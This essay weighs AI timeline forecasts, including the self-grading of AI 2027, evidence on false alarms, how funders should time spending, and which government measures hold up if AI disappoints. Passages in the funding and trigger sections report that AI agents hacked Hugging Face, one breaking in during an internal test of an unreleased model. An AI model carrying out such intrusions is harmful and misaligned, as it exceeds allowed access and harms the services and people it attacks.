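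Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that, overall, progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expected computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

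The 65% is an average over categories, which the graders used because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Averaging over the 15 predictions would have given 75%. The result also depends on the starting point. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the project explained that the very low grade for AI's contribution to research came mostly from a revised estimate of how much AI had already been helping in early 2025. Because of an error in one of the original graphs, the length of tasks AI could complete was either slightly ahead of schedule or a third behind it, depending on which version of the forecast the graders used.

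Forecasters with no stake in the scenario also had mixed results. In a survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse, respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. Their forecast for the leading companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure.

Members of the AI Futures Project lengthened their forecasts during 2025. Sarma and colleagues describe Kokotajlo as moving his from about 2027 to about 2030. One piece of evidence was a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. The project then shortened its forecasts in 2026. In August, it regraded *AI 2027* and put progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace.

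By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated from METR's report that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. A similar measure had done worst in February. They then published a list of possible reasons why their own model had been too slow, but admitted that they could not reach firm conclusions.

This is good practice, though the grades are less reliable than they look. The graders were grading their own predictions, and their assessment moved from well behind schedule to ahead of it within nine months. That change came partly from real progress and partly from better evidence about what was happening inside one company. If METR's estimate is too high, *AI 2027* may again be behind schedule.

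### Do false alarms destroy trust?

People who warn about AI often worry that the public will ignore them if a predicted date passes without the event. The best evidence on this comes from weather warnings, because forecasters issue thousands of them and about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for other influences on casualties such as the strength of the storm. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share (roughly the typical difference between areas) raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. Trainor and colleagues (2015) interviewed about 800 people and found that those in counties with more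 false alarms were less likely to take shelter.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect in a survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents would protect themselves, and people who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to say they would take shelter. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Both surveys found that people had little idea how often their local warnings had been false.

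Hurricane research also mostly suggests that false alarms do little to discourage people from evacuating later. In 1996 officials ordered people to leave parts of the South Carolina coast for Hurricane Bertha and again for Hurricane Fran, but both storms struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter (1998) found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether residents left the second time. Baker (1991) reviewed surveys from 12 hurricanes between 1961 and 1989 and also found little sign that unnecessary evacuations made people less willing to leave again.

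The studies measure different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, but areas with many false alarms could differ from others in ways the study did not measure. Surveys record what people say they did or would do, and many people overstate how careful they are. False alarms probably have a real but modest effect for tornadoes, and most people still respond to warnings.

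In the experiment most useful to forecasters, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide each night whether to pay to treat a town's roads against ice, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. When the forecast also gave the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions, presumably because they could see that a forecast of a 30% chance of ice was not a mistake just because no ice formed.

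None of this applies directly to AI. A resident of Oklahoma may hear several tornado warnings a year and can see the damage when one is right. Transformative AI would arrive only once, so nobody can learn from experience how often its forecasters are right. AI forecasts also come from rival groups, some of which sell AI, rather than from a single trusted agency. For these reasons, AI forecasters' reputations may be more fragile.

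### The lesson people draw from a flying saucer group

Critics sometimes compare AI forecasters to the subjects of *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue believers. The researchers and their assistants secretly joined her small group. According to the book, when no flood came, the most committed members believed more strongly and began eagerly seeking converts for the first time. The case became a famous illustration of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

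Thomas Kelly disputes nearly all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), which uses newly opened papers from the researchers' archives. Kelly found that the group had been seeking converts well before the date, that it broke up soon after, and that Martin withdrew the prediction. The researchers had also influenced the group they were supposed to observe. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, and members of the team invented psychic messages. Kelly concludes that the researchers knew their main claims were false.

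Martin did go on claiming to receive messages from space for decades. But one small group that undercover researchers had helped to steer is very poor evidence about how people behave when forecasts fail. Hardyck and Braden (1962) had already failed to repeat the finding. They studied a religious group whose members spent 42 days in shelters waiting for a nuclear war. When no war came, the members kept their faith but did not try to recruit anyone.

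AI forecasters may well cling to a failed forecast, as people in any field do, but readers can check this against what they publish. The *AI 2027* group moved its dates later when progress in 2025 fell short of its expectations, the opposite of what the book would predict. Its return to 2027 would be more worrying if the group had no new evidence to cite.

### The backlash of 2025

Soon after the release of GPT-5, two White House advisers treated the argument as settled. Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now effectively proved wrong. David Sacks, who led the administration's work on AI, said that "doomer" predictions had failed because one company was supposed to pull ahead of the others, but the leading models were performing at similar levels.

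Sacks had a point that the race between the companies was close, and the *AI 2027* graders later agreed that it was much closer than they had predicted. But no prominent forecaster had predicted AGI by August 2025, so no predicted date had passed. A disappointing product was a reason to move some probability to later years, as several forecasters did, but it could not show that AGI was far away.

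Some safety researchers, including former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, had feared this kind of reaction, worrying that very early dates would damage the whole field's credibility if they proved wrong. It is hard to tell how much damage the episode did, because the administration had opposed strict AI rules since January 2025 and GPT-5 was probably just a convenient argument for a policy it already preferred. The damage was also not permanent for everyone. By November 2026, Mother Jones found that some sceptics of these warnings had partly changed their minds.

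The next test may come by May 2027. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very many people or someone overthrows the government. Suppose he meant 10% and a sceptic would say 1%. If neither event happens, an observer who had trusted them equally should lean towards the sceptic by only 52 to 48, because Christiano gave that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic gave it 99%. But Christiano gave no number with his remark, so many people will treat it as a failed prediction of disaster.

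The more confident forecasters were in a prediction that fails, the more trust they should lose. Suppose one forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and another gives it 10%. If the year passes without one, an observer who had trusted them equally should now favour the second by about 69 to 31.

### Forecasts that survive a miss

Forecasters can best protect themselves by publishing their full probability distribution and repeating it whenever someone asks for a year. If the predicted event hasn't happened by 2030, a forecaster who said in 2026 that there was a one in four chance it would come after 2037 can point to that statement, while one who said only "2028" has to explain what they really meant.

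Forecasters should also leave room for mistakes in their own methods. In 2025 the model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland moved his own forecast to 2030 because he suspected the model had flaws nobody had found, and by August 2026 he thought the later date looked better. Such an allowance can also be wrong in the other direction, as the events of November suggested.

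Forecasters should state the conditions of a forecast before its date passes. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, for example, assume that nobody slows development, so a missed date would be little evidence against them if governments imposed a long pause in 2027. But this assumption could become an excuse for any miss, since there will always have been some official delay. The project could prevent that by saying now how large a slowdown would count, such as a six-month halt to large training runs at the three leading companies.

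Good forecasts also include estimates that people can check before the predicted date. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as productive, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that AI could replace those programmers once the speed-up reached about 20 times. Going from twice normal speed to 20 times means the gain grows from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

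Kokotajlo's forecast also gives earlier dates to check. If he is right, AI should be making programmers about 3 times as fast by January 2027, 5 times by June and 9 times by November. If careful studies next summer still find that AI only doubles their speed, he should postpone his predicted date then, without waiting for 2028. He should also say in advance which kind of study he would accept. Staff surveys are weak evidence, because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

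Vague forecasts by companies also need to be made specific enough to test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for making a prediction, but says it should have been more precise and included intermediate steps. It therefore restates the prediction so that it can be proved wrong, and explains why it will probably fail. The date is now only a few months away, and outsiders can judge the prediction by a standard written before the result was known.

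A public record of past forecasts also helps. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions each year. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. This is admirably open, but a count cannot show whether the forecasters were overconfident, because a 48% success rate would be excellent for events they thought unlikely and poor for events they thought nearly certain. To show that, they would need to attach a probability to each prediction.

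Scenarios need the most careful labelling, because their detail makes them both persuasive and unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific events can expose problems nobody would otherwise notice. If a story has ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. Its writers can still learn a lot by checking which details failed. They should tell readers at the start how likely they think the main events are by the date in the title, because many people will remember only the title.

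## How should funders divide money between early and late arrival?

A funder who wants to prepare for advanced AI has to decide when to spend its money. Money saved for research in 2035 may be useless if advanced AI arrives in 2028, but whatever the funder spends this year won't be available later. For a philanthropy, this is partly a decision about how fast to use up its endowment. Public research councils usually have to spend each year's budget on time, so they make a similar choice through the length of the projects they support.

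### Two models with opposite answers

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) compares safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. Cotton-Barratt assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so each doubling of total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work then adds less to that chance if other people will do a lot more before AI arrives. This lowers the value of extra work for late arrival, since many people will have decades to work on the problem, whereas only those already working can help if AI comes early.

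His first model finds the value of extra work for early arrival, relative to late arrival, by multiplying three ratios:

**(chance of early ÷ chance of late) × (relevance of today's work to early ÷ to late) × (total work late arrival will get ÷ total work early arrival will get)**

The median estimates from a few of his colleagues were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work for early arrival was about three times as valuable as work for late arrival, even though the colleagues thought late arrival was four or five times as likely.

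The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a field that grows by an extra 1% today will still be 1% larger decades later. It replaces the last two ratios with a comparison of how much work each case has already received. The median estimate was that late arrival had received three times as much as early arrival. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work for early arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the models. He favoured separate efforts for each case, with the late-arrival work designed mainly to bring more people into the field.

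These estimates are old. His early period ends in 2035, and some forecasters now think arrival by then is at least 50% likely. If the probability is 50% and the other medians stay the same, the models give 15 and 3, so both favour early arrival. But past spending has also changed. If funders have by now put twice as much into early arrival as into late, the second model gives 0.5, which favours late arrival by two to one.

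### How fast to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models the choice between spending and saving for a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI turns out well. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI development, and invests the rest.

In the model, spending adds to a stock of research and a stock of influence, but doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research or 15% more influence. Research loses about 3% of its value a year, while influence loses half its value in under three years and becomes more expensive as competitors seek it too. The two stocks determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success rises slowly with preparation at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The model weights the chance of success in each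 year by the probability that AGI arrives that year, and a computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. Cook admits that he thought about some of the roughly 40 inputs for only five minutes. The table shows the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure for two of the hard cases.

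| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% a year, and in some cases up to 35%, but that they were spending at most 3%. The best rate is lower when timelines are longer, because savings have more time to grow and AGI is less likely to arrive before the funder has used them. The table's median AGI dates were 8, 18 and 28 years away in 2022, so the middle row fits a funder whose median is now 2044.

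A funder with no confidence in any one row can use a later version of the model, in which Cook let nearly all the inputs vary at random. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) also estimates what a funder gains by correcting a mistaken timeline. Correcting from a medium timeline to a short one raised the expected benefit by 40%, while correcting from short to medium raised it by 20%, so in this model saving too much is worse than spending too fast.

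Cook and Corlouer say the model's biggest weakness is that it doesn't handle research paid for by anyone else well. This matters most if AGI is far away, because universities and companies would then have decades to contribute. The main version also leaves out market crashes. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, had $32.3 billion. More than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after they published.

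### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Much of the new money for AI safety depends on the share prices of two companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the company's IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion in 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*.

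Alexander Berger, who runs the large funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors have about $400 billion between them. He warns that this figure depends on two potentially volatile valuations. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the founders' pledge is also voluntary and revocable. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

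Todd (2024) warned in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* that a crash could halve donors' wealth, partly because their other investments would probably fall at the same time. If a capability stall caused the crash, safety researchers would have more time but less money.

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion and spends 10% of its assets a year. AI shares rise by 60% if progress is fast and fall by 60% if it stalls, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The foundation's other investments keep their value.

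| Share of assets in AI companies | Yearly budget if progress is fast | Yearly budget if progress stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $148 million | $52 million |
| 20% | $112 million | $88 million |

If the foundation has promised $60 million a year to doctoral students and research centres, a stall leaves it $8 million short with the first portfolio and $28 million to spare with the second. It might also spend more slowly after a stall, which is the better choice in Cook and Corlouer's model. If it spent 6% a year, the first portfolio would provide only $31 million.

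Todd's one consolation is that a crash in AI shares would probably come when advanced AI looked further away and the danger less urgent. But an economic disappointment could also bring AI shares down while leaving the danger as urgent as before. The short post *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* raises the worse possibility that AI shares fall because AI has gone badly, just when donations are needed most.

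*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, written by a sceptic in late 2025, predicts a huge financial crash but does not expect it to dry up the movement's funding. Even so, a foundation can protect its long-term grants fairly cheaply by selling enough AI shares to cover what it has already promised and keeping that money in safer investments, or by paying several years of a grant in advance.

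### Holding AI shares on purpose

Mission-correlated investing gives some donors a reason to keep their AI shares. *When to diversify?* defines it as investing so as to have more money when money can do more good. For example, a donor who wants to limit climate change might buy oil shares because they would pay best if oil companies thrived and the climate got worse. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* cites a 2019 proof by Roth Tran that, under fairly weak assumptions, philanthropists should invest more in such companies than they would for profit alone, though the proof does not show how much more.

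The foundation in the example can work this out if each doubling of its budget adds the same amount of good. Call that amount a if progress is fast and b if it stalls, and let x be the share of assets in AI companies. Because the two outcomes are equally likely, the foundation should maximise a × ln(1 + 0.6x) + b × ln(1 − 0.6x), which gives:

**x = (a − b) / (0.6 × (a + b))**

If money is equally useful whether AI progress is fast or stalls, the foundation should hold no AI shares. If money is twice as useful when progress is fast, the foundation should hold 56% of its portfolio in AI shares, and if it is three times as useful, 83%. Keeping everything in AI shares makes sense only if money does at least four times as much good when progress is fast. If money would do more good after a stall, perhaps because other donors had left, the foundation should bet against AI shares.

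In this example, AI shares have no higher expected return than other investments, but Todd thinks they could do far better. He expects that if transformative AI arrived, AI companies could grow from about 5% of the stock market to more than half, so donors who owned the whole market would miss over 90% of the gains available from AI shares.

*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* argues against using AI investments as a hedge, based on data up to 2022. An AI portfolio works as a hedge only if its price rises when AI advances faster, and the essay estimates that correlation at 0.3 at best, where 1 is a perfect match. Chip company shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI tests, barely higher than the 0.15 for large American companies. Under most of the assumptions tested, a well-diversified portfolio did more good. However, in 2022 the companies doing the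 most AI research earned most of their money from other things. Anthropic's shares should follow AI progress more closely, but they could still fall if a competitor overtook it.

Owning AI shares also creates a conflict of interest. A commenter on Todd's essay compares it to climate donors investing in oil, and worries that donors who expect their shares to multiply in value will be reluctant to support a pause in AI development. Another commenter suggests holding the shares in a charitable fund, so that the donor can't profit personally. The first commenter replies that most donors would still like an extra billion dollars to give away. Todd thinks selling would cost too much in the scenarios that matter most, but he is uneasy about the conflict.

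Diversifying looks wise for donors with most of their wealth in Anthropic or OpenAI, unless they are confident that money will be several times as useful if progress is fast. New wealth is also hardest to use well in the fastest scenarios.

### Which grants lose value

Grants differ greatly in how long they take to pay off. The times in this table are rough.

| Grant | Time to pay off | If AI arrives around 2028 | If AI arrives after 2040 |
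|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent technical work on current models | Months to 2 years | Keeps most of its value | Loses most of it if AI designs change |
| Short fellowships and other field-building | 2–7 years | Loses much of its value, but the first graduates can help | Can grow for decades |
| Doctoral training | 4–7 years | Loses most of its value, apart from research done along the way | Keeps its value if graduates can change topics |
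| New institutions | 3–10 years | Loses most of its value unless the staff are already in place | Keeps its value if funding lasts |
| Foundational research | 5–20 years | Loses nearly all of it, unless AI speeds up the research | Keeps the most, since it depends least on current designs |

Urgent technical work can lose value quickly. Cook and Corlouer guessed that if AGI did not arrive until 2050, only 1–30% of the research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful.

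Field-building has a good record, at least among the grants that funders mention. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) cites MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety. In 2019 it was a student side project, and Coefficient gave it $250,000. Its first group had five fellows. It now takes several groups of around 100 a year, and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger, the CEO, chose this example because it succeeded, so it can't show how often such grants fail. He also wonders whether slow projects will keep producing such good results as AI speeds up.

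Institutions that funders build slowly can also be useful in an emergency. In July 2026 a group of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Redwood Research, which Coefficient had helped to start, to help analyse the attack. A funder who waited for the attack to start such a group would have been too late.

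Public research councils are well suited to fund doctoral training and foundational research because their money comes from taxes, which depend much less on AI shares than the wealth of Anthropic's founders does. If private donors cut back after a stall, councils could keep supporting students and research groups, unless ministers repeated the cuts of the 1970s. Councils can lower the risk to students by guaranteeing funding for the whole degree and letting them change topic if AI changes. Philanthropies can move faster and fund work that governments are not ready to support. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that people trained with charitable money could later work for regulators.

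### What large funders say they are doing

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025 and was on course for $2 billion in 2026. Berger describes its AI giving as diversified, with an emphasis on work that seems useful in many futures. He explains how the organisation is preparing for both early and late arrival but gives no percentage split between them.

To prepare for early arrival, Coefficient has put a senior staff member in charge of projects that would be useful if AI came soon. It also simplified its approval process for one large round of technical safety grants. Its spending on technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. For later years, some of its teams are creating new organisations that could absorb much more money in 2027 and 2028. This takes a lot of staff time, so Berger accepted that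 AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026. If he had to choose, he would put longer-term growth first. By longer-term he means two or three years, which is less time than most doctoral students need to finish.

Good Ventures, Coefficient's largest funder, is also spending faster. It is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that they are approaching a rate of giving that would eventually use up their money.

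The newer funders have published less about their plans. In the Asterisk discussion, the political theorist Rob Reich noted that the OpenAI Foundation had promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026. That is less than 1% of what its stake was worth in 2025, compared with the 5% a year that American private foundations must pay out. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, but The New Indian Express reports that the fund will be a company, with no minimum payout and no duty to file public tax returns. Both funders are new and may start giving faster, but it isn't clear from either promise whether the money will go to preparing for early or late arrival.

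### Should other causes discount the years after 2035?

Funders outside AI face a version of the same problem. If AI might transform medicine or work by 2035, a health or education programme that pays off after that date could be worth less than it appears. Suppose p is the chance that such a transformation comes first, and s is the share of the programme's benefit that would survive it. The programme is then worth this fraction of its original value:

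**1 − p × (1 − s)**

With p at 50% and s at 50%, it keeps 75% of its value. With p at 20%, it keeps 90%.

Reich gives one conditional argument for a discount. If AGI brings material abundance in 10 or 20 years, fewer causes will need charity afterwards, so donors who believe this should give their money away quickly. Economists would add that people gain less from each extra pound as they become much richer. A radiographer training college that opens in 2034 might also train people for work that AI already does. And if AI causes a catastrophe, benefits due after it may never arrive.

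Reich's argument is mainly about when to give, and it does not weaken the case for saving lives now. A child who survives malaria in 2027 will still be alive in 2040, and would gain more from surviving if life were much better by then, so s could be above 100% for a life-saving programme. Primary schooling also has benefits that don't depend on future wages, such as being able to read a medicine label or take part in politics.

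Abundance may also reach poor countries late, or not at all. Berger points out that the people who benefit from a malaria vaccine don't vote in American elections and have too little money to influence drug companies. Very capable AI would not automatically change either fact. And if AI disappoints, programmes that funders had cut could take years to rebuild.

Commenters on the sceptic's post about the AI bubble have a similar dispute. One argues that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade justifies the movement's spending on AI safety, even after counting what other causes lose. Another replies that this depends on how likely transformative AI is to arrive much later and how dangerous other threats, such as nuclear war, are in the meantime. Both are right that a funder has to compare the alternatives, but a small chance of early arrival does not settle the comparison.

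A single discount for everything after 2035 would be a mistake, because s varies so much between programmes. A health funder could apply no discount to vaccination and clean water, apply a moderate one to training for jobs that AI may soon do, and check whether this changes which programmes rank highest. With p and s both at 50%, a programme whose benefits arrive late keeps three quarters of its undiscounted value, so it still beats any alternative that does less good than that. Estimates of what health and education programmes achieve are often uncertain by more than a quarter, so better evidence about the programmes may be more useful than a better AI forecast.

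## What should governments do that still makes sense if AI disappoints?

Governments will have to deal with whatever AI does or fails to do, so they can't prepare for only one date when advanced AI might arrive. Some measures would be worthwhile in every case. Sarma and colleagues list four: technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking how capable those systems are becoming, and forums where countries can coordinate. These measures don't rely on any particular design of AI, so they would keep their value even if researchers abandoned today's methods.

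Other measures are timeline-contingent, such as strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if AI arrives early. Sarma and colleagues also include waiting to see what happens to jobs before helping workers, because that works only if officials have time to react.

### Which measures keep their value

The ratings in this table are rough. "Early" means that transformative AI arrives by about 2030, and "late" means after about 2040.

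| Measure | Early | Late | Never | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Very high | High | Moderate, for buying and checking ordinary AI | Low, but rebuilding takes years |
| Model evaluation | Very high | High, if testers keep the tests current | Moderate | Low |
| Incident reporting | High | High, as records build up | Moderate | Very low |
| Cyber and biological defence | Very high | High | High, against criminals and natural disease | Low, but old dangers return |
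| Unemployment insurance | High, if it can grow quickly | High | High in any recession | High, since people rely on it |
| Retraining | Low if AI soon does the new jobs too | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Licensing | High, if officials can recognise a dangerous model | Uncertain | Mostly a burden | High |
| Emergency powers | High, if officials have rehearsed | Moderate | Low, with a risk of abuse | Low to repeal, high after use |

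Almost every other measure depends on technical staff. An official who understands AI could test a dangerous model in 2028 or stop a ministry from buying a bad chatbot in 2045. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart, despite Britain's smaller economy (Bullock 2026).

Testers also need access to the models. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American companies signed an accord with President Trump that relied largely on voluntary steps, such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Companies could drop voluntary audits if money became tight, as it probably would after a stall.

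Incident reporting is cheap, and if AI stalled, officials would still learn from the reports how existing models fail. California's SB 53 (*Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act now has largely the same scope and core requirements, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

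Cyber and biological defence may be the safest investment. Hospitals need to fix weak software whether the attacker is an amateur hacker or an advanced AI, and a laboratory that quickly identifies new viruses would also help in a natural pandemic.

Licensing, which would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model, is much more of a gamble. It could prevent a disaster if dangerous AI came early. If AI stalled, though, it would mainly protect the large companies that already had licences, and they would probably lobby against repealing it.

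Emergency powers do little harm until someone uses them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) describes a bill that would let the US Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Congress could easily repeal such a law, but repeal would not undo the harm if a hospital had spent a week without a system it relied on. A government could also misuse the power against a company it disliked, whether or not transformative AI ever arrived.

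Bullock and his co-author, Christoph Winter, want governments to hire experts, build up testing and require companies to share information now, but avoid heavy restrictions until far more advanced AI exists. They call this "radical optionality". Bullock accepts that libertarians may not trust officials to leave new powers unused, and that people who are confident strict rules would do more good than harm will think the plan too weak. A commenter raises a more practical problem, which is that a government can spend years building expertise and lose it after one election. By the commenter's account, a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 lets the president fire anyone at will at the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates much of the technology industry.

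The cheaper measures are also more likely to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, up to June 2026, American states had passed modest AI laws that resembled existing industry practice, while the strictest proposals failed. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and their ideas range from technical standards to a bank-style charter for AI companies. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns that many of these may not become law before the 2028 election cycle.

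### What evidence should prompt each policy

Sarma and colleagues recommend basing each area of policy on a different kind of evidence. Security policy should respond to what AI systems have been shown to be able to do, so officials need to test models before companies release them. They also need to check whether a new ability, such as designing a dangerous pathogen, would help a real attacker, who may lack the laboratory skills to use it.

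Governments can hold off on labour policy spending until they see changes in the economy, such as job losses, falling wages or a jump in productivity. But they need to start preparing earlier, because it takes years to find room in their budgets for higher unemployment benefits, set up retraining, and create benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. Sarma and colleagues add that if AI quickly automated much office work, even these measures might not be enough, because comparable new jobs might not appear.

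Governments should keep supporting research even if AI disappoints, because research programmes and training take years to produce results, and stopping and restarting them is expensive. Britain learned this when it cut AI research in the 1970s and tried to expand it again in the 1980s. Governments can still change what they fund, and steady support for students and laboratories doesn't commit them to buying ever more chips.

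A government that followed this advice would not need to know whether AI had stalled. If AI had stalled, security rules would stay at the level existing models justified, extra spending on displaced workers would rise only as much as actual job losses required, and researchers would keep working.

### Why automatic triggers often fail

A trigger is an observable event, agreed beforehand, that starts, stops or reopens a policy. Sarma and colleagues doubt that triggers should set off major responses automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and scored almost perfectly on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and none of these milestones changed policy dramatically. Officials struggle to define a threshold in advance, experts dispute what it means once AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

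Recent attempts to write rules that force officials to act when a milestone is reached have gone badly enough to justify doubts about such rules. Officials may still need them, given that they have let one milestone after another pass without acting.

SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Those models therefore appear to fall outside the definition, although Anthropic is a leading AI developer.

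Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for an industry-wide limit on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, and OpenAI's later model o3 had 0.902. But o3 was much more capable, scoring 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. A ban on losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

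The shutdown bill in Congress has a similar gap. It covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face. The bill probably would not have covered the break-in that prompted it, because the break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

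Triggers work better when they depend on something simple that officials already measure. American states, for instance, pay unemployment benefits for longer when the unemployment rate passes set levels. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted a second outbreak of a given size to be the trigger for flu vaccination, and that would also have been easy to recognise.

A trigger based on AI capabilities should usually start a review without fixing the response in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make planners reconsider whether AI progress will be slow: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. A government could commit to publishing a decision, with reasons, within 60 days of either event. It could also release money for extra testing automatically, since that would do little harm if the alarm were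 false.

### Laws that can lapse or grow

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire a year later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. Among other things, the act requires that people be told when they are dealing with generative AI instead of a human in licensed professions such as accountancy and nursing. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) moved the expiry date to 1 July 2027.

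The Act also created a state AI office, which can agree to relax rules temporarily for a company trying out an AI product. Under the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), each agreement lasts up to 12 months and the office can extend it twice, by another 12 months each time, so special treatment for a product that disappoints will run out. The office must audit how the company uses the product, can end the agreement at any time, and reports to legislators every year.

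The weakness in Utah's approach is that the expiry date applies to the office as well as its agreements. If legislators lost interest in AI early in 2027, the state would lose its experts too. Sunset clauses are better suited to restrictions and special powers, which should end once nobody can justify them.

For staff and testing, a review date is safer, because it requires someone to examine the evidence but closes nothing by default. Under SB 53, for example, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's main definitions. The department could therefore soon propose a fix for the 10^26 threshold, though legislators would have to adopt it.

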